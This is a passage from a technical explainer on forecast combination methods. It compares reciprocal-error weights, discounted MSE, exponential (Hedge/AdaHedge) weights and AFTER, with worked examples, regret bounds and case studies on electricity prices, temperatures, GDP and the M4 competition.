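| 1/MSE⁵ (κ = 5) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 10.21 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 10.73 |

The 1/MAE row matches the 1/RMSE row because, for unbiased normal errors, MAE is always about 0.8 times RMSE. The two rules differ when one forecaster is usually close but occasionally far off. Suppose A, B and C have MAEs of 0.64, 0.80 and 0.80, and C's higher RMSE comes from a few large misses. B and C then each get a reciprocal-MAE weight of 0.31.

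These rules penalize larger errors only mildly. A forecaster whose RMSE is 10% higher than another's gets 9% less weight under 1/RMSE, 17% less under 1/MSE and 32% less with κ = 2.

Correlation between the forecasts' errors favors a larger κ. At a correlation of 0.6, the best weights for A and B are 0.76 and 0.24, which correspond to a κ of about 2.6. But a high power also magnifies accidental differences in past error, which favors a smaller κ when the record is short.

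Elliott points out that rank weights fall steeply even when the forecasters are nearly equal. With RMSEs of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, reciprocal-MSE weights are all within 0.01 of one third, but the rank weights are still 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. A tiny change in error that swaps the top two forecasters also swaps their weights. But rank weights limit the effect of one extreme error, which can at most move a forecaster to last place.

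### How much history to use

Bates and Granger proposed five weighting rules. Three of them ignore correlation and differ in how they treat old errors. One adds up squared errors over the last v periods. Another moves the weights only part of the way towards their new values each period. For example, if last period's weight was 0.50, the value calculated from the new errors is 0.80, and the analyst puts 80% on the old weight and 20% on the new value, the result is 0.56. The third uses the whole record but counts recent errors more.

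Stock and Watson (2004) developed this last idea into what is now usually called the discounted MSE. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, each forecaster's error total at time T is

Dᵢ = e²ᵢ,T + δe²ᵢ,T₋₁ + δ²e²ᵢ,T₋₂ + …

and its weight is 1/Dᵢ divided by the sum of all the reciprocals. With δ = 1 every error counts equally. With δ = 0.9, one of the values that *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors* (2015) uses, an error seven periods old counts a little under half as much as the latest one.

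Suppose forecaster F has errors of 1, 1, 2 and 2 over four months, and forecaster G has 2, 2, 1 and 1.

| History used | F's total | G's total | Weight on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four months equally | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Discounting with δ = 0.9 | 9.14 | 8.06 | 0.53 |
| Discounting with δ = 0.5 | 6.38 | 3.00 | 0.68 |
| Last two months only | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |

The weights in the lower rows are right if G really has become the better forecaster, but if the pattern is luck, they depend too heavily on four numbers. Wang and colleagues note that rolling windows and discounting suit relationships that change, but add noise and perform badly when the relationships are stable.

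The noise in the weights can be large. If two equally accurate forecasters have independent, normally distributed errors, reciprocal-MSE weights based on ten errors each will give one of them at least three quarters of the total weight about one time in ten, by chance alone. With 50 errors each, the share reached one time in ten is only about 62%.

*High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025) compares ways to combine 16 models, including both extremes of window length. One version uses an expanding window and the other sets v = 1, so the weights depend only on the latest error. With v = 1, a model that happened to miss by 0.1 gets 100 times the weight of one that missed by 1.

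### Averaging before or after taking the reciprocal

Longer windows protect against this problem only if the analyst averages the errors before taking the reciprocal. If the analyst instead averages the reciprocals of the individual errors, a single lucky forecast can dominate the average however long the window is.

Suppose over four days a steady forecaster always misses by 1, while a lucky one misses by 0.01 once and by 3 on the other days. Their MAEs are 1 and 2.25, so reciprocal-MAE weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The averages of their daily reciprocal errors are 1 and 25.25, and weights proportional to these averages would give the lucky forecaster 96% of the total. A single error of zero would make the average infinite.

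Erturan (2025), in *A Novel Performance-Based Time Series Forecast Combination Method*, avoids this while still using daily reciprocals. Erturan objects that under the usual rules, one bad miss drags down a forecaster that was accurate on every other date. The method takes the reciprocal of each absolute error, rescales the reciprocals on each date so that the best forecaster scores 1 and the worst 0, and averages the scores over the last ten dates. In the four-day example, the steady forecaster would get 0.75 and the lucky one 0.25. No date can count for more than any other, but a near-zero error still distorts the scores on its own date. If three forecasters miss by 0.01, 1 and 2, they score 1, 0.005 and 0, so the middle one scores almost the same as the worst despite being twice as accurate.

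Erturan combined seven neural networks on three classic series: Canadian lynx trappings, sunspots and the pound–dollar exchange rate. The table gives each method's MSE relative to that of the equal average.

| | Lynx (14 test points) | Sunspots (67) | Exchange rate (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/MSE | +6.7% | −0.3% | −0.1% |
| 1/RMSE | +3.7% | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| Reciprocal rank | +8.1% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
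| Erturan's method | +4.4% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Best single network in hindsight | +1.8% | +0.3% | −0.2% |

The choice of rule barely mattered except on the lynx series, which has a very short test period. Reciprocal ranks did worst of the four on every series. Squared and absolute error again gave different results on lynx and sunspots, where the best combination had a lower MSE than any single network, but the best single network had a lower MAE than any combination.

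### Units, weak forecasters and duplicates

Reciprocal weights don't depend on the units of the data. Switching from degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every temperature error by 1.8, and this factor cancels when the reciprocals are divided by their sum. (Weights proportional to exp(1/error), which some researchers use, lack this property.)

Reciprocal weights never drop a forecaster. Any finite error has a positive reciprocal, so many weak forecasters can together outweigh a good one. If one forecaster has an RMSE of 1 and nineteen others have an RMSE of 3, reciprocal-MSE weights give each weak forecaster a ninth of the good one's weight, but the nineteen together get 68% of the total. Raising the exponent κ on the reciprocal MSE from 1 to 2 cuts their share to 19%. Another option is to remove the worst forecasters before calculating the weights.

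The most serious weakness, already seen with identical forecasters, is that copies of a model add to its total weight. If the errors of A, B and C are uncorrelated, reciprocal-MSE weights are the best possible. Adding exact copies of C, the least accurate of the three, then raises C's total weight above its best value.

| Times C appears | Total weight on C | Weight on A | Combination's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
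| 1 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

By its third appearance, C has more weight than A, and when it appears ten times, the combination is worse than A alone, which has an RMSE of 0.80. Repeating C harms the equal average even more, raising its RMSE to 1.01 at ten appearances.

Several versions of one neural network can distort the weights in much the same way as exact copies, and they are harder to spot. In principle, the full variance-minimising formula accounts for the overlap, but its estimated weights become unstable when models are near-duplicates. A simple remedy is to average similar models first and treat each group's average as one forecaster. With exact copies, this restores the weights from before the copies were added.

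### Nordic electricity prices

A recent study of electricity prices has a set of forecasters with this kind of overlap. Adeli Sadabad, Hesamzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Driver Identification and PCA-Augmented Selection—Shrinkage Framework for Nordic System Price Forecasting*, forecast the next day's 24 hourly prices on the Nordic market, using data from 2015 to May 2024. They combined four models:

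- VARX, a statistical model that regresses all 24 prices on earlier prices and on outside factors such as hydropower output
- LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences
- LSTM-XGBoost, which adds gradient-boosted decision trees that predict the LSTM's errors
- LSTM-CNN, which uses a convolutional neural network for the same purpose

Three of the four therefore build on the same network. For the reciprocal-RMSE combination, Adeli Sadabad and colleagues averaged each model's RMSE over the 24 hours, took reciprocals to get the weights, and kept them fixed throughout the evaluation. They calculated these RMSEs on in-sample data, which can understate the errors of flexible models. For constrained least squares, they used the non-negative weights summing to one that minimised the in-sample squared error. The neural combiner was another LSTM that took the four models' forecasts as inputs.

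| Forecast | RMSE, averaged over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| VARX | 15.37 |
| LSTM | 14.14 |
| LSTM-CNN | 13.90 |
| LSTM-XGBoost | 13.28 |
| Equal average | 13.33 |
| Neural combiner | 13.30 |
| Reciprocal RMSE | 13.22 |
| Constrained least squares | 13.16 |

Reciprocal weights beat the equal average by 0.8% and the best single model in hindsight by 0.5%, but the equal average had the lower RMSE in 13 of the 24 hours. The models were so close in accuracy that a large difference was unlikely. Weights computed from the RMSEs in the table would have ranged only from 0.23 for VARX to 0.27 for LSTM-XGBoost.

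Even these small margins are uncertain. In three of the 24 hours, the equal average's reported RMSE is higher than the mean of the four members' RMSEs, which is impossible if it averaged those same forecasts, so the combinations may have used slightly different versions of the models. A Temporal Fusion Transformer, a larger neural network that was not part of the combinations, had an RMSE of 13.14, slightly better than all four of them.

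Adeli Sadabad and colleagues did much better by removing the overlap. In their own method, they kept only VARX and LSTM-XGBoost and applied the variance-minimising formula, including the correlation, which gave weights of about 0.25 and 0.75. This lowered the RMSE to 12.69, and compressing the neural model's inputs lowered it to 12.28. The equal average also gives VARX a quarter of the weight, but it spreads the rest over three related networks, two of which are less accurate than LSTM-XGBoost.

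## Exponential weights

Unlike reciprocal weights, exponential weights can effectively drop a forecaster once its accumulated losses are large enough. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Vovk (1990) and Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). Online-learning researchers also call it Hedge, or the exponentially weighted average forecaster.

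### Three meanings of "exponential"

Forecasters use the word for three different calculations:

- *Exponential weights* are proportional to exp(−η × L), where L is a forecaster's cumulative loss (its squared or absolute errors added up so far) and η (eta) is the learning rate.
- *Weights proportional to exp(1/error)*, which an entry in the M4 competition used, start from an average error instead of a cumulative one.
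- *Exponential discounting* is the method already described of counting old errors less than recent ones. Any weighting scheme can use it.

The exp(1/error) rule gives different weights when the units of the errors change. If A, B and C have RMSEs of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, it gives them weights of 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, almost the same as reciprocal-RMSE weights. Writing the same errors in a unit ten times larger, as 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, changes the weights to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.01.

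According to Pfitzner and colleagues, the US National Weather Service's National Blend of Models discounts old errors exponentially, but then computes its weights from the reciprocals of the discounted errors rather than with an exponential formula.

The rest of this section is about exp(−η × L).

### The algorithm

1. Give each of the N forecasters a weight of 1/N.
2. Collect their forecasts and issue the weighted average.
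3. When the outcome arrives, calculate each forecaster's loss for that round.
4. Multiply each weight by exp(−η × loss).
5. Divide the weights by their sum and return to step 2.

Here are three rounds with squared-error loss and η = 0.5. Each cell with three numbers lists A, B and C in that order.

| Round | Weights | Forecasts | Combination | Outcome | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 10, 12, 11 | 11.00 | 10 | 0, 4, 1 |
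| 2 | 0.57, 0.08, 0.35 | 11, 13, 12 | 11.50 | 12 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 | 12, 11, 13 | 12.40 | 11 | 1, 0, 4 |
| 4 | 0.69, 0.15, 0.15 | | | | |

After round 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1 for A, exp(−2) = 0.14 for B and exp(−0.5) = 0.61 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives the weights for round 2. By round 4, B and C have the same weight because each has a cumulative loss of 5. The order of the errors does not affect the weights. A's perfect forecast in round 1 causes no difficulty here, whereas a reciprocal rule would require dividing by zero.

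The combination's cumulative loss is 3.22 and A's is 2, so the regret is 1.22. The equal average's loss would also have been 2. Three rounds are too few to learn much, and with η = 0.5 the weights change sharply after errors of this size.

### Choosing the learning rate

With cumulative losses of 2, 5 and 5, different learning rates give very different weights.

| η | Weight on A | Weight on B and on C |
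|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.002 |

The combination becomes an equally weighted average as η approaches zero. When η becomes very large, all the weight goes to the forecaster with the smallest cumulative loss, a rule called follow-the-leader.

Follow-the-leader works well if the leader seldom changes. Ballarin and colleagues cite a result that its regret is at most the number of changes of leader times the largest gap between forecasters' losses in any round. It can do very badly when the leader changes often. Suppose forecaster F has losses of 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while G has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, the current leader always loses 1. After 101 rounds, F and G have each lost about 50, while follow-the-leader has lost at least 100.

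The right η also depends on the units. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies squared errors by 3.24, so η must be divided by 3.24 to keep the same weights.

### Drift towards one model

Exponential weights depend on the difference between the forecasters' cumulative losses, which grows without limit when one forecaster is steadily more accurate. Reciprocal weights depend on the ratio of their average losses, which approaches a constant. Suppose two forecasters have steady average squared errors of 0.5 and 0.6, a gap of 0.1 per period, and η is 0.5.

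| Periods | Exponential: weight ratio | Exponential: weight on the better one | Reciprocal MSE: weight ratio | Reciprocal MSE: weight on the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 12.2 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 148 | 0.99 | 1.20 | 0.55 |

Exponential weights therefore drift towards a single model unless the analyst discounts old losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted loss gap in this example never exceeds 1, so the weight ratio never exceeds 1.65.

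Drift toward the best forecaster is useful when many of the others are poor. In the earlier case of one forecaster with an RMSE of 1 and nineteen with an RMSE of 3, reciprocal-MSE weights permanently give the nineteen 68% of the total. Exponential weights with η = 0.05 give them about 26% after ten periods and under 1% after twenty.

But as the weights drift toward the better forecaster, they lose the gain from averaging forecasts whose errors differ. If the two forecasters in the table have unbiased, uncorrelated errors, reciprocal-MSE weights are the best possible and give an MSE of 0.27. After 100 periods, the exponential weights give 0.49, barely better than the 0.50 of the better forecaster alone. The best non-negative weights would drop the weaker forecaster only if the correlation between the errors were above about 0.91.

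The weights can become very unequal even when neither forecaster is better. Suppose two forecasters have independent, normally distributed errors with an RMSE of 1. After 100 periods, their cumulative squared errors will typically differ by about 20 through luck. With η = 0.5, there is more than an 80% chance that one of them then has at least 90% of the weight. A smaller η makes this less likely, but it also slows the removal of bad forecasters.

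### Regret bounds

Exponential weights have a regret guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes and forecasts, provided the losses stay within a known range. *MetaCURL* (2024) gives the two standard bounds.

- For any convex loss between 0 and 1, which includes squared and absolute error on that scale, regret after T rounds is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) reduces this to √(T ln N / 2).
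- For losses that satisfy a stronger condition called exp-concavity, regret is at most (ln N)/η, however many rounds there are. Squared error meets the condition for η up to ½ when forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, as *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) notes. With η = ½ the bound is 2 ln N.

The proof of the squared-error bound is short. This version follows *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017).

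1. Exp-concavity means that exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast. Its value at the weighted average is therefore at least the weighted average of its values: exp(−η × combination's loss) ≥ Σ wᵢ exp(−η × lossᵢ).
2. The right-hand side is the sum by which step 5 of the algorithm divides. Forecaster i's new weight is its old weight times exp(−η × lossᵢ), divided by that sum. Rearranging gives: combination's loss − lossᵢ ≤ (1/η) × ln(new weight / old weight).
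3. Adding this up over all rounds cancels every weight except the first and last, which leaves: regret against forecaster i ≤ (1/η) × ln(final weight / first weight).
4. The first weight is 1/N and the final weight can't exceed 1, so the regret is at most (ln N)/η.

Whenever the combination does worse than some forecaster, that forecaster gains weight, but the total it can gain is limited. For other convex losses, the inequality in step 1 can fail slightly. By Hoeffding's lemma, the shortfall is at most η/8 per round, which adds up to the extra term ηT/8.

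With ten forecasters, the bounds are:

| | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex loss: tuned η | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Convex loss: regret at most | 10.7 | 33.9 |
| Convex loss: regret per round | 0.107 | 0.034 |
| Squared error, η = 0.5: regret at most | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Squared error, η = 0.5: regret per round | 0.046 | 0.0046 |

The guarantee is much weaker for MAE than for MSE, because absolute error is convex but not exp-concave. After 1,000 rounds, the combination's MAE could still exceed the best forecaster's by up to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.0046 for MSE.

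Even an excess MSE of 0.0046 is large if the best forecaster is very accurate. If its RMSE is 0.10, its MSE is 0.01, and under the bound the combination's RMSE could be as high as 0.12 after 1,000 rounds and 0.24 after 100. Increasing the number of forecasters from 10 to 1,000 only triples the bound on total excess squared error, from 4.6 to 13.8.

The range condition is a serious limitation in practice because the analyst has to know the largest squared error that any forecaster will make in advance to set η, and extreme values in the data can make that error very large. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) gives the squared-error bound for data on any scale as 2 ln N times this largest error. In the three-round example the largest squared error was 4, so η should have been ⅛, and the bound would have been 8.8.

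For general convex losses, tuning η also requires knowing T. One way to avoid this is to let η fall over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) shows that setting η = √(4 ln N / t) in round t keeps regret below √(T ln N), about 41% more than the bound with T known. The weights still shift toward the better forecaster, but more slowly. With two forecasters and a steady loss gap of 0.1, the weight ratio is about 5 after 100 rounds and 190 after 1,000.

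None of these bounds guarantees that the combination will beat the single model that turns out to be best, though differences among the forecasts may allow it to.

The gradient trick modifies the rule so that its benchmark is the best fixed weighted average in hindsight, which is at least as good as the best single model. It replaces each forecaster's squared error with 2(f_c − y)fᵢ, which measures whether more weight on that forecaster would have moved the combination towards the outcome. Suppose A, B and C forecast 10, 12 and 11, the combination f_c is 10.8 and the outcome y is 11. Under the ordinary rule C gains most because it was exactly right, but with the gradient trick B gains most because the combination was too low and B had the highest forecast. Pfitzner and colleagues give the regret bound as M√(2T ln N), where M is the largest possible size of the replacement losses.

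### AFTER

Statisticians have a close relative of exponential weights called AFTER, a method of "exponential re-weighting" from Yang (2004), in *Combining Forecasting Procedures*. Instead of asking for a learning rate, AFTER estimates the typical size of each forecaster's errors and asks how probable its actual errors were. *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors* gives the general formula. In each period, a forecaster's weight is multiplied by

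(1/s) × h(e/s)

where e is its latest error, s is an estimate of its error size from earlier periods and h is an assumed probability density. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one.

If h is the normal density and all forecasters share the same s, AFTER is the exponential rule with squared-error loss and η = 1/(2s²). If each forecaster has its own s and the error sizes are steady, the ratio of two forecasters' weights after T periods is roughly the inverse ratio of their RMSEs raised to the power T. AFTER then resembles reciprocal-RMSE weights with an exponent that grows by one every period. For A and B, with RMSEs of 0.8 and 1.0, the ratio of A's weight to B's is 1.25 after one period and about 15 after twelve.

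How much a single large error changes the weights depends on the choice of density. Suppose two forecasters both have s = 1, and in one period the first has an error of 1 while the second has a much larger error. The table shows the factor by which that period changes the ratio of their weights.

| Density | Miss of 5 | Miss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (squared error) | 160,000 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Double-exponential (absolute error) | 55 | 8,100 |
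| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom | 49 | 660 |

Under the normal version, a single outlier can reduce a good forecaster's weight to almost zero. The double-exponential version, which uses each forecaster's past MAE as s, is a more natural choice for anyone who cares about MAE or expects occasional outliers. *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors* proposes the Student's t version for data with even more extreme errors.

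### Matching the best forecaster or improving on it

AFTER aims to match the best candidate forecast, and Yang shows that its expected squared error is at most a constant multiple of that candidate's, plus a penalty. Other methods, such as Bates and Granger's variance-minimising weights or a regression of the outcome on the forecasts, try to improve on the best candidate by estimating the best weights. Yang warns that these methods can instead do much worse than the best candidate, because the estimated weights vary so much.

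*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) compares matching the best of N forecasters with finding the best fixed weights. Over T periods, the first adds an error of order (ln N)/T to the MSE, and the second adds one of order N ln(1 + T/N)/T when T is larger than N². Ignoring constants, the second error is 20 times the first with ten forecasters and 1,000 periods.

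Two of their examples show when each aim makes sense. In both, we can assume that every variable and the noise have a variance of 1 and that the models have enough data to estimate their coefficients.

In the first example, the outcome is x plus noise. One forecaster knows x and the other always forecasts the mean. The informed forecaster has an MSE of 1 and the equal average has 1.25, so it is best to find the informed forecaster and use it alone. In all of Qian and colleagues' simulations of this case, AFTER beat regression weights and roughly matched or beat the equal average.

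In the second example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and each forecaster knows only one of the two variables. Each has an MSE of 2, while the equal average has 1.5, an RMSE 13% lower. AFTER had a larger error than the equal average because the forecasters are equally good, so shifting weight towards either one wastes information. When the noise was small, regression did better than the equal average, because the best weights are 1 and 1, and an average's weights must sum to one. When the noise was large, regression did worse than the equal average.

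An analyst seldom knows in advance which case applies, so Qian and colleagues suggest running AFTER twice. The first run combines the original forecasters, and the second combines that result with the equal average and the regression forecast. In the simulations, this did about as well as a single run of AFTER in the first case and about as well as the better of regression and the equal average in the second.

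Ordinary exponential weights can also include the equal average as an extra forecaster. Adding it to ten others raises the squared-error bound only from 4.6 to 4.8 and guarantees that the combination will perform nearly as well as the equal average too. *Combining Forecasts for Universally Optimal Performance*, a later paper by Qian, Rolling and colleagues, uses a statistical test to judge whether a combination can realistically improve on the best forecaster.

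### Temperatures in France

Pfitzner and colleagues tested exponential weights on temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. They combined up to eleven forecasts: three from weather models, the same three corrected by random forests, and five quantiles from a corrected ensemble. The quantiles included deliberately biased forecasts, such as a temperature with a 10% chance of being too high. Each station and lead time, from 6 to 84 hours, had its own set of weights.

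The formula for the tuned η requires the number of rounds and the largest possible loss, and it prepares for a worst case that Pfitzner and colleagues consider too pessimistic for weather, since the atmosphere is not trying to defeat anyone's forecasts. They got better results with an adaptive rule from Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2006), in *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice*:

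η = min(1/B, C√(ln N / V))

B is the largest gap between two forecasters' losses so far, rounded up to a power of two, and C is a constant. V is the sum, over past rounds, of the weighted variance of the forecasters' losses. When the forecasters with substantial weight perform similarly, V grows slowly, so η stays higher than it would if their losses differed a lot.

| Forecast | RMSE (°C) |
|---|---|
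| Equal average | 1.41 |
| Best single model in hindsight | 1.37 |
| National Blend of Models | 1.31 |
| Exponential weights | 1.27 |
| Exponential weights with the gradient trick | 1.25 |
| Best fixed weighted average in hindsight | 1.23 |

Basic exponential weights had an RMSE 10% lower than the equal average and 7% lower than the best single model, even though that model was chosen with hindsight for each station and lead time. With the gradient trick, these margins grew to 11% and 9%, and the improvement over the best single model was statistically significant at every station and lead time. The study doesn't report MAE.

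The National Blend of Models comes closest to a test of reciprocal weights on the same data. Pfitzner and colleagues adapted it to use squared errors, discounted by 2.5% a day for most of the year and 5% in summer. Exponential weights with the gradient trick had an RMSE about 5% lower than the blend's, and the difference was significant in 87% of cases. This doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting rule, because the blend also corrects each forecaster's bias first and gives older errors much less weight. After the correction the forecasts are more alike, and the blend's weights stay fairly close to equal.

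Regret bounds were a poor guide to which algorithm performed best. Two newer algorithms with more refined bounds, MLprod and MLpol, had RMSEs of 1.31 and 1.38 without the gradient trick, both worse than plain exponential weights.

The study also shows how drift can hurt the combined forecast. The weights of the biased quantiles quickly fell close to zero, which was right on average. But for about ten days one December, every forecaster for Chamonix was too warm except the two lowest quantiles, which the algorithm hardly used because their past losses were so large. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2026) discusses rules that let such weights recover.

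### US economic growth

Ballarin and colleagues combined 1,000 neural networks at a time to forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead, over 48 quarters. They used echo state networks, whose internal connections (the "reservoir") are drawn at random and stay fixed. Only the output layer needs fitting, so producing many networks takes little computation, but each network's accuracy depends on its random draw.

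The reciprocal-weight benchmark, rolling MSE, gives each network a weight proportional to 1/(MSE + ε). The MSE covers a rolling window of recent quarters, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The exponential schemes include one with a constant η, one with a falling η, and AdaHedge, which sets η from past results. AdaHedge starts by following the leader. It then lowers η as the cumulative gap grows between the networks' weighted average loss and −(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ exp(−η × lossᵢ), a quantity from the regret proof.

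The table shows MSE relative to a constant forecast of the average growth in the fitting data. All three columns use networks with separate reservoirs for monthly and daily data. Types A and B differ in their internal settings.

| Forecast | Type B, random draws only | Type B, varied settings | Type A, varied penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network from earlier work | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.901 |
| Equal average | 0.730 | 0.832 | 0.741 |
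| Reciprocal rolling MSE | 0.727 | 0.802 | 0.713 |
| Exponential, constant η | 0.688 | 0.630 | 0.629 |
| Exponential, falling η | 0.686 | 0.603 | 0.616 |
| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 | 0.588 |
| Follow-the-leader | 0.587 | 0.465 | 0.907 |

In these three cases, AdaHedge's RMSE is 9% to 22% below that of reciprocal weights. It had a lower MSE than both reciprocal weights and the equal average in all 16 ensembles that Ballarin and colleagues tried. It also always beat a simple regression of growth on its previous value, which scored 0.758.

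The middle column shows why reciprocal weights performed poorly. Its networks also differ in how fast their memory fades and in the penalty that shrinks their fitted coefficients. For about a fifth of them, the penalty was so strong that their forecasts shrank almost to zero. Reciprocal weights kept all of these networks in the average, and with 1,000 members their RMSE was only 2% lower than the equal average's. The exponential schemes could remove the bad networks and benefit from the good ones.

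Most of the gain seems to have come from finding a good network rather than from averaging, since follow-the-leader normally uses only one network at a time and often did best. When the networks differed only in their random draws, its MSE was no higher than those of the best individual networks. But it was also the least reliable scheme, doing worse than the equal average in two of the 16 ensembles, including the one in the last column, while AdaHedge still did well in both.

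## The two schemes applied to the same forecasts

Ballarin and colleagues found a large advantage for exponential weights, but they combined 1,000 neural networks at a time, some of them nearly useless. Most analysts have a handful of reasonable models, and it is less clear how strongly their weights should favour the most accurate one. Three studies applied both gentle and sharp weighting rules to the same forecasts. The sharp rule was exp(1/error) in two of them and the standard exponential rule, exp(−η × loss), in the third.

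### Third place in the M4 competition

Entrants in the M4 competition in 2018 forecast 100,000 series, from hourly to yearly. *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' summary, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The six entries that relied on machine learning alone did poorly, and none beat the organisers' benchmark combination. The machine learning result is now out of date, because the strongest single model in the 2025 benchmark described below is a pretrained neural network.

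Pawlikowski and Chorowska (2018), in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models*, describe the entry that came third. It worked as follows:

1. Sort the series into 13 classes by frequency and, for yearly, quarterly and monthly data, by whether they have a trend or a seasonal pattern. Each class gets its own pool of models, such as exponential smoothing, ARIMA (another name for Box-Jenkins models) and simple trend lines.
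2. For each series, make one-step-ahead forecasts with every model in the pool from several recent origins, refitting each time. Yearly series had 3 origins, quarterly series 8, monthly series 10 and hourly series 24.
3. Score each forecast by sMAPE and average each model's scores to get S.
4. Turn the scores into weights with one of three formulas: 1/S, 1/S² or exp(1/S).
5. Refit the models to the whole series, forecast the full horizon and take the weighted average.

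The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, is the average of

2|y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

which divides each miss by the average of the outcome and the forecast. Like MASE, it has no units, so it allows comparisons across series. Despite its name it isn't quite symmetric. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 0.105 and a forecast of 110 scores 0.095.

For each frequency, Pawlikowski and Chorowska held back the end of every series and chose the formula that gave the combination the smallest error there.

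| Frequency | Formula chosen |
|---|---|
| Yearly, quarterly, monthly, daily | 1/S² |
| Hourly | 1/S |
| Weekly | exp(1/S) |

Pawlikowski and Chorowska had used the squared version while choosing the pools, which favored it, and they acknowledge that this may explain its success. Replacing sMAPE with MSE in step 3 made no noticeable difference. But when they tried the alternatives on the yearly, quarterly and monthly test data after the competition, changing the formula had a major effect on accuracy in all three groups.

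They considered the choice of models even more important. For each class, they started with every available model and tried removing them one at a time, beginning with the least accurate. They restored a model only if removing it had increased the combination's error on the held-back data. The best combination never included all the models, nor just a few of the most accurate ones. The naive forecast was often the worst model on its own but often improved the combination.

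On daily series, Pawlikowski and Chorowska found no pool that clearly beat the naive forecast alone. They used the naive forecast for 61% of the series and a weighted combination for only 6%. For the remaining 33%, they found the stretch of data in the competition that most resembled the end of the series and copied what came after it. If a series is close to a random walk, meaning that its changes are unpredictable, no weighting rule can do much better than the naive forecast, which repeats the last value.

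### From errors to weights in one series

The same paper includes a worked example of the weights for series Q123, which is quarterly, runs from 2005 to the third quarter of 2014, and has a trend but no seasonal pattern. Its pool contains eight models. One of them, the Theta method, made eight one-step forecasts with sMAPEs between 0.1% and 1.3%. These average 0.73%, or 0.00735 as a fraction, so the method's unscaled weight is 1/0.00735², or about 18,500. Dividing this by the total for all eight models gives a weight of 0.155.

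The table shows each model's past score, its weight, and its error over the next eight quarters. The past scores of the other seven models can be calculated from their published weights. ETS is a family of exponential smoothing models.

| Model | Past sMAPE (S) | Weight, 1/S² | sMAPE over the next eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.64% | 0.205 | 2.71% |
| ARIMA | 0.64% | 0.202 | 0.65% |
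| ETS with a damped trend | 0.67% | 0.186 | 1.34% |
| Theta | 0.73% | 0.155 | 2.03% |
| Optimised Theta | 0.74% | 0.152 | 2.06% |
| ETS without a trend | 1.02% | 0.081 | 3.49% |
| Linear trend | 2.16% | 0.018 | 3.61% |
| Historical mean | 13.1% | 0.0005 | 18.61% |

The combination's sMAPE was 0.18%, less than a third of that of ARIMA, the best single model in hindsight. Forecasts from the three models with the largest weights were too high in every quarter and those from the other five were too low, so their errors largely cancelled.

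We can use the published forecasts to work out what the other rules would have achieved.

| Forecast | sMAPE over the next eight quarters |
|---|---|
| Equal average | 2.95% |
| 1/S | 0.50% |
| 1/S² (the rule actually used) | 0.18% |
| exp(1/S), with S as a fraction | 2.25% |
| exp(1/S), with S as a percentage | 0.98% |
| Selected single model (ETS) | 2.71% |
| Best single model in hindsight (ARIMA) | 0.65% |

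The equal average did badly because it included the historical mean, which forecast 1,506 throughout while the series climbed past 1,860. Both reciprocal rules gave that model almost no weight and divided the rest fairly evenly among the good models.

With S as a fraction, exp(1/S) gives much more concentrated weights, with 0.78 on ETS, 0.22 on ARIMA and almost nothing on the rest. The past scores of ETS and ARIMA differ by less than 1%, which could easily be luck. ETS was also a poor model to weight most heavily at longer horizons. Its forecast was only 12 units too high in the first quarter but 83 too high by the eighth. The weights couldn't account for this because they were based on one-step scores.

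One series isn't enough to show which rule is best in general. The same formula could well have performed best on a series where ETS kept its lead.

### Why exp(1/error) depends on the units

In the last example, writing the same scores as percentages instead of fractions changed the weight on ETS from 0.78 to 0.18. This happens because the ratio of two models' exponential weights is exp(1/E₁ − 1/E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are their errors. Switching to percentages makes both errors 100 times larger and the difference between their reciprocals 100 times smaller, but it doesn't change reciprocal weights.

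For forecasters A, B and C from the running example, the rules give:

| Errors of A, B and C | exp(1/error) weights | 1/error weights |
|---|---|---|
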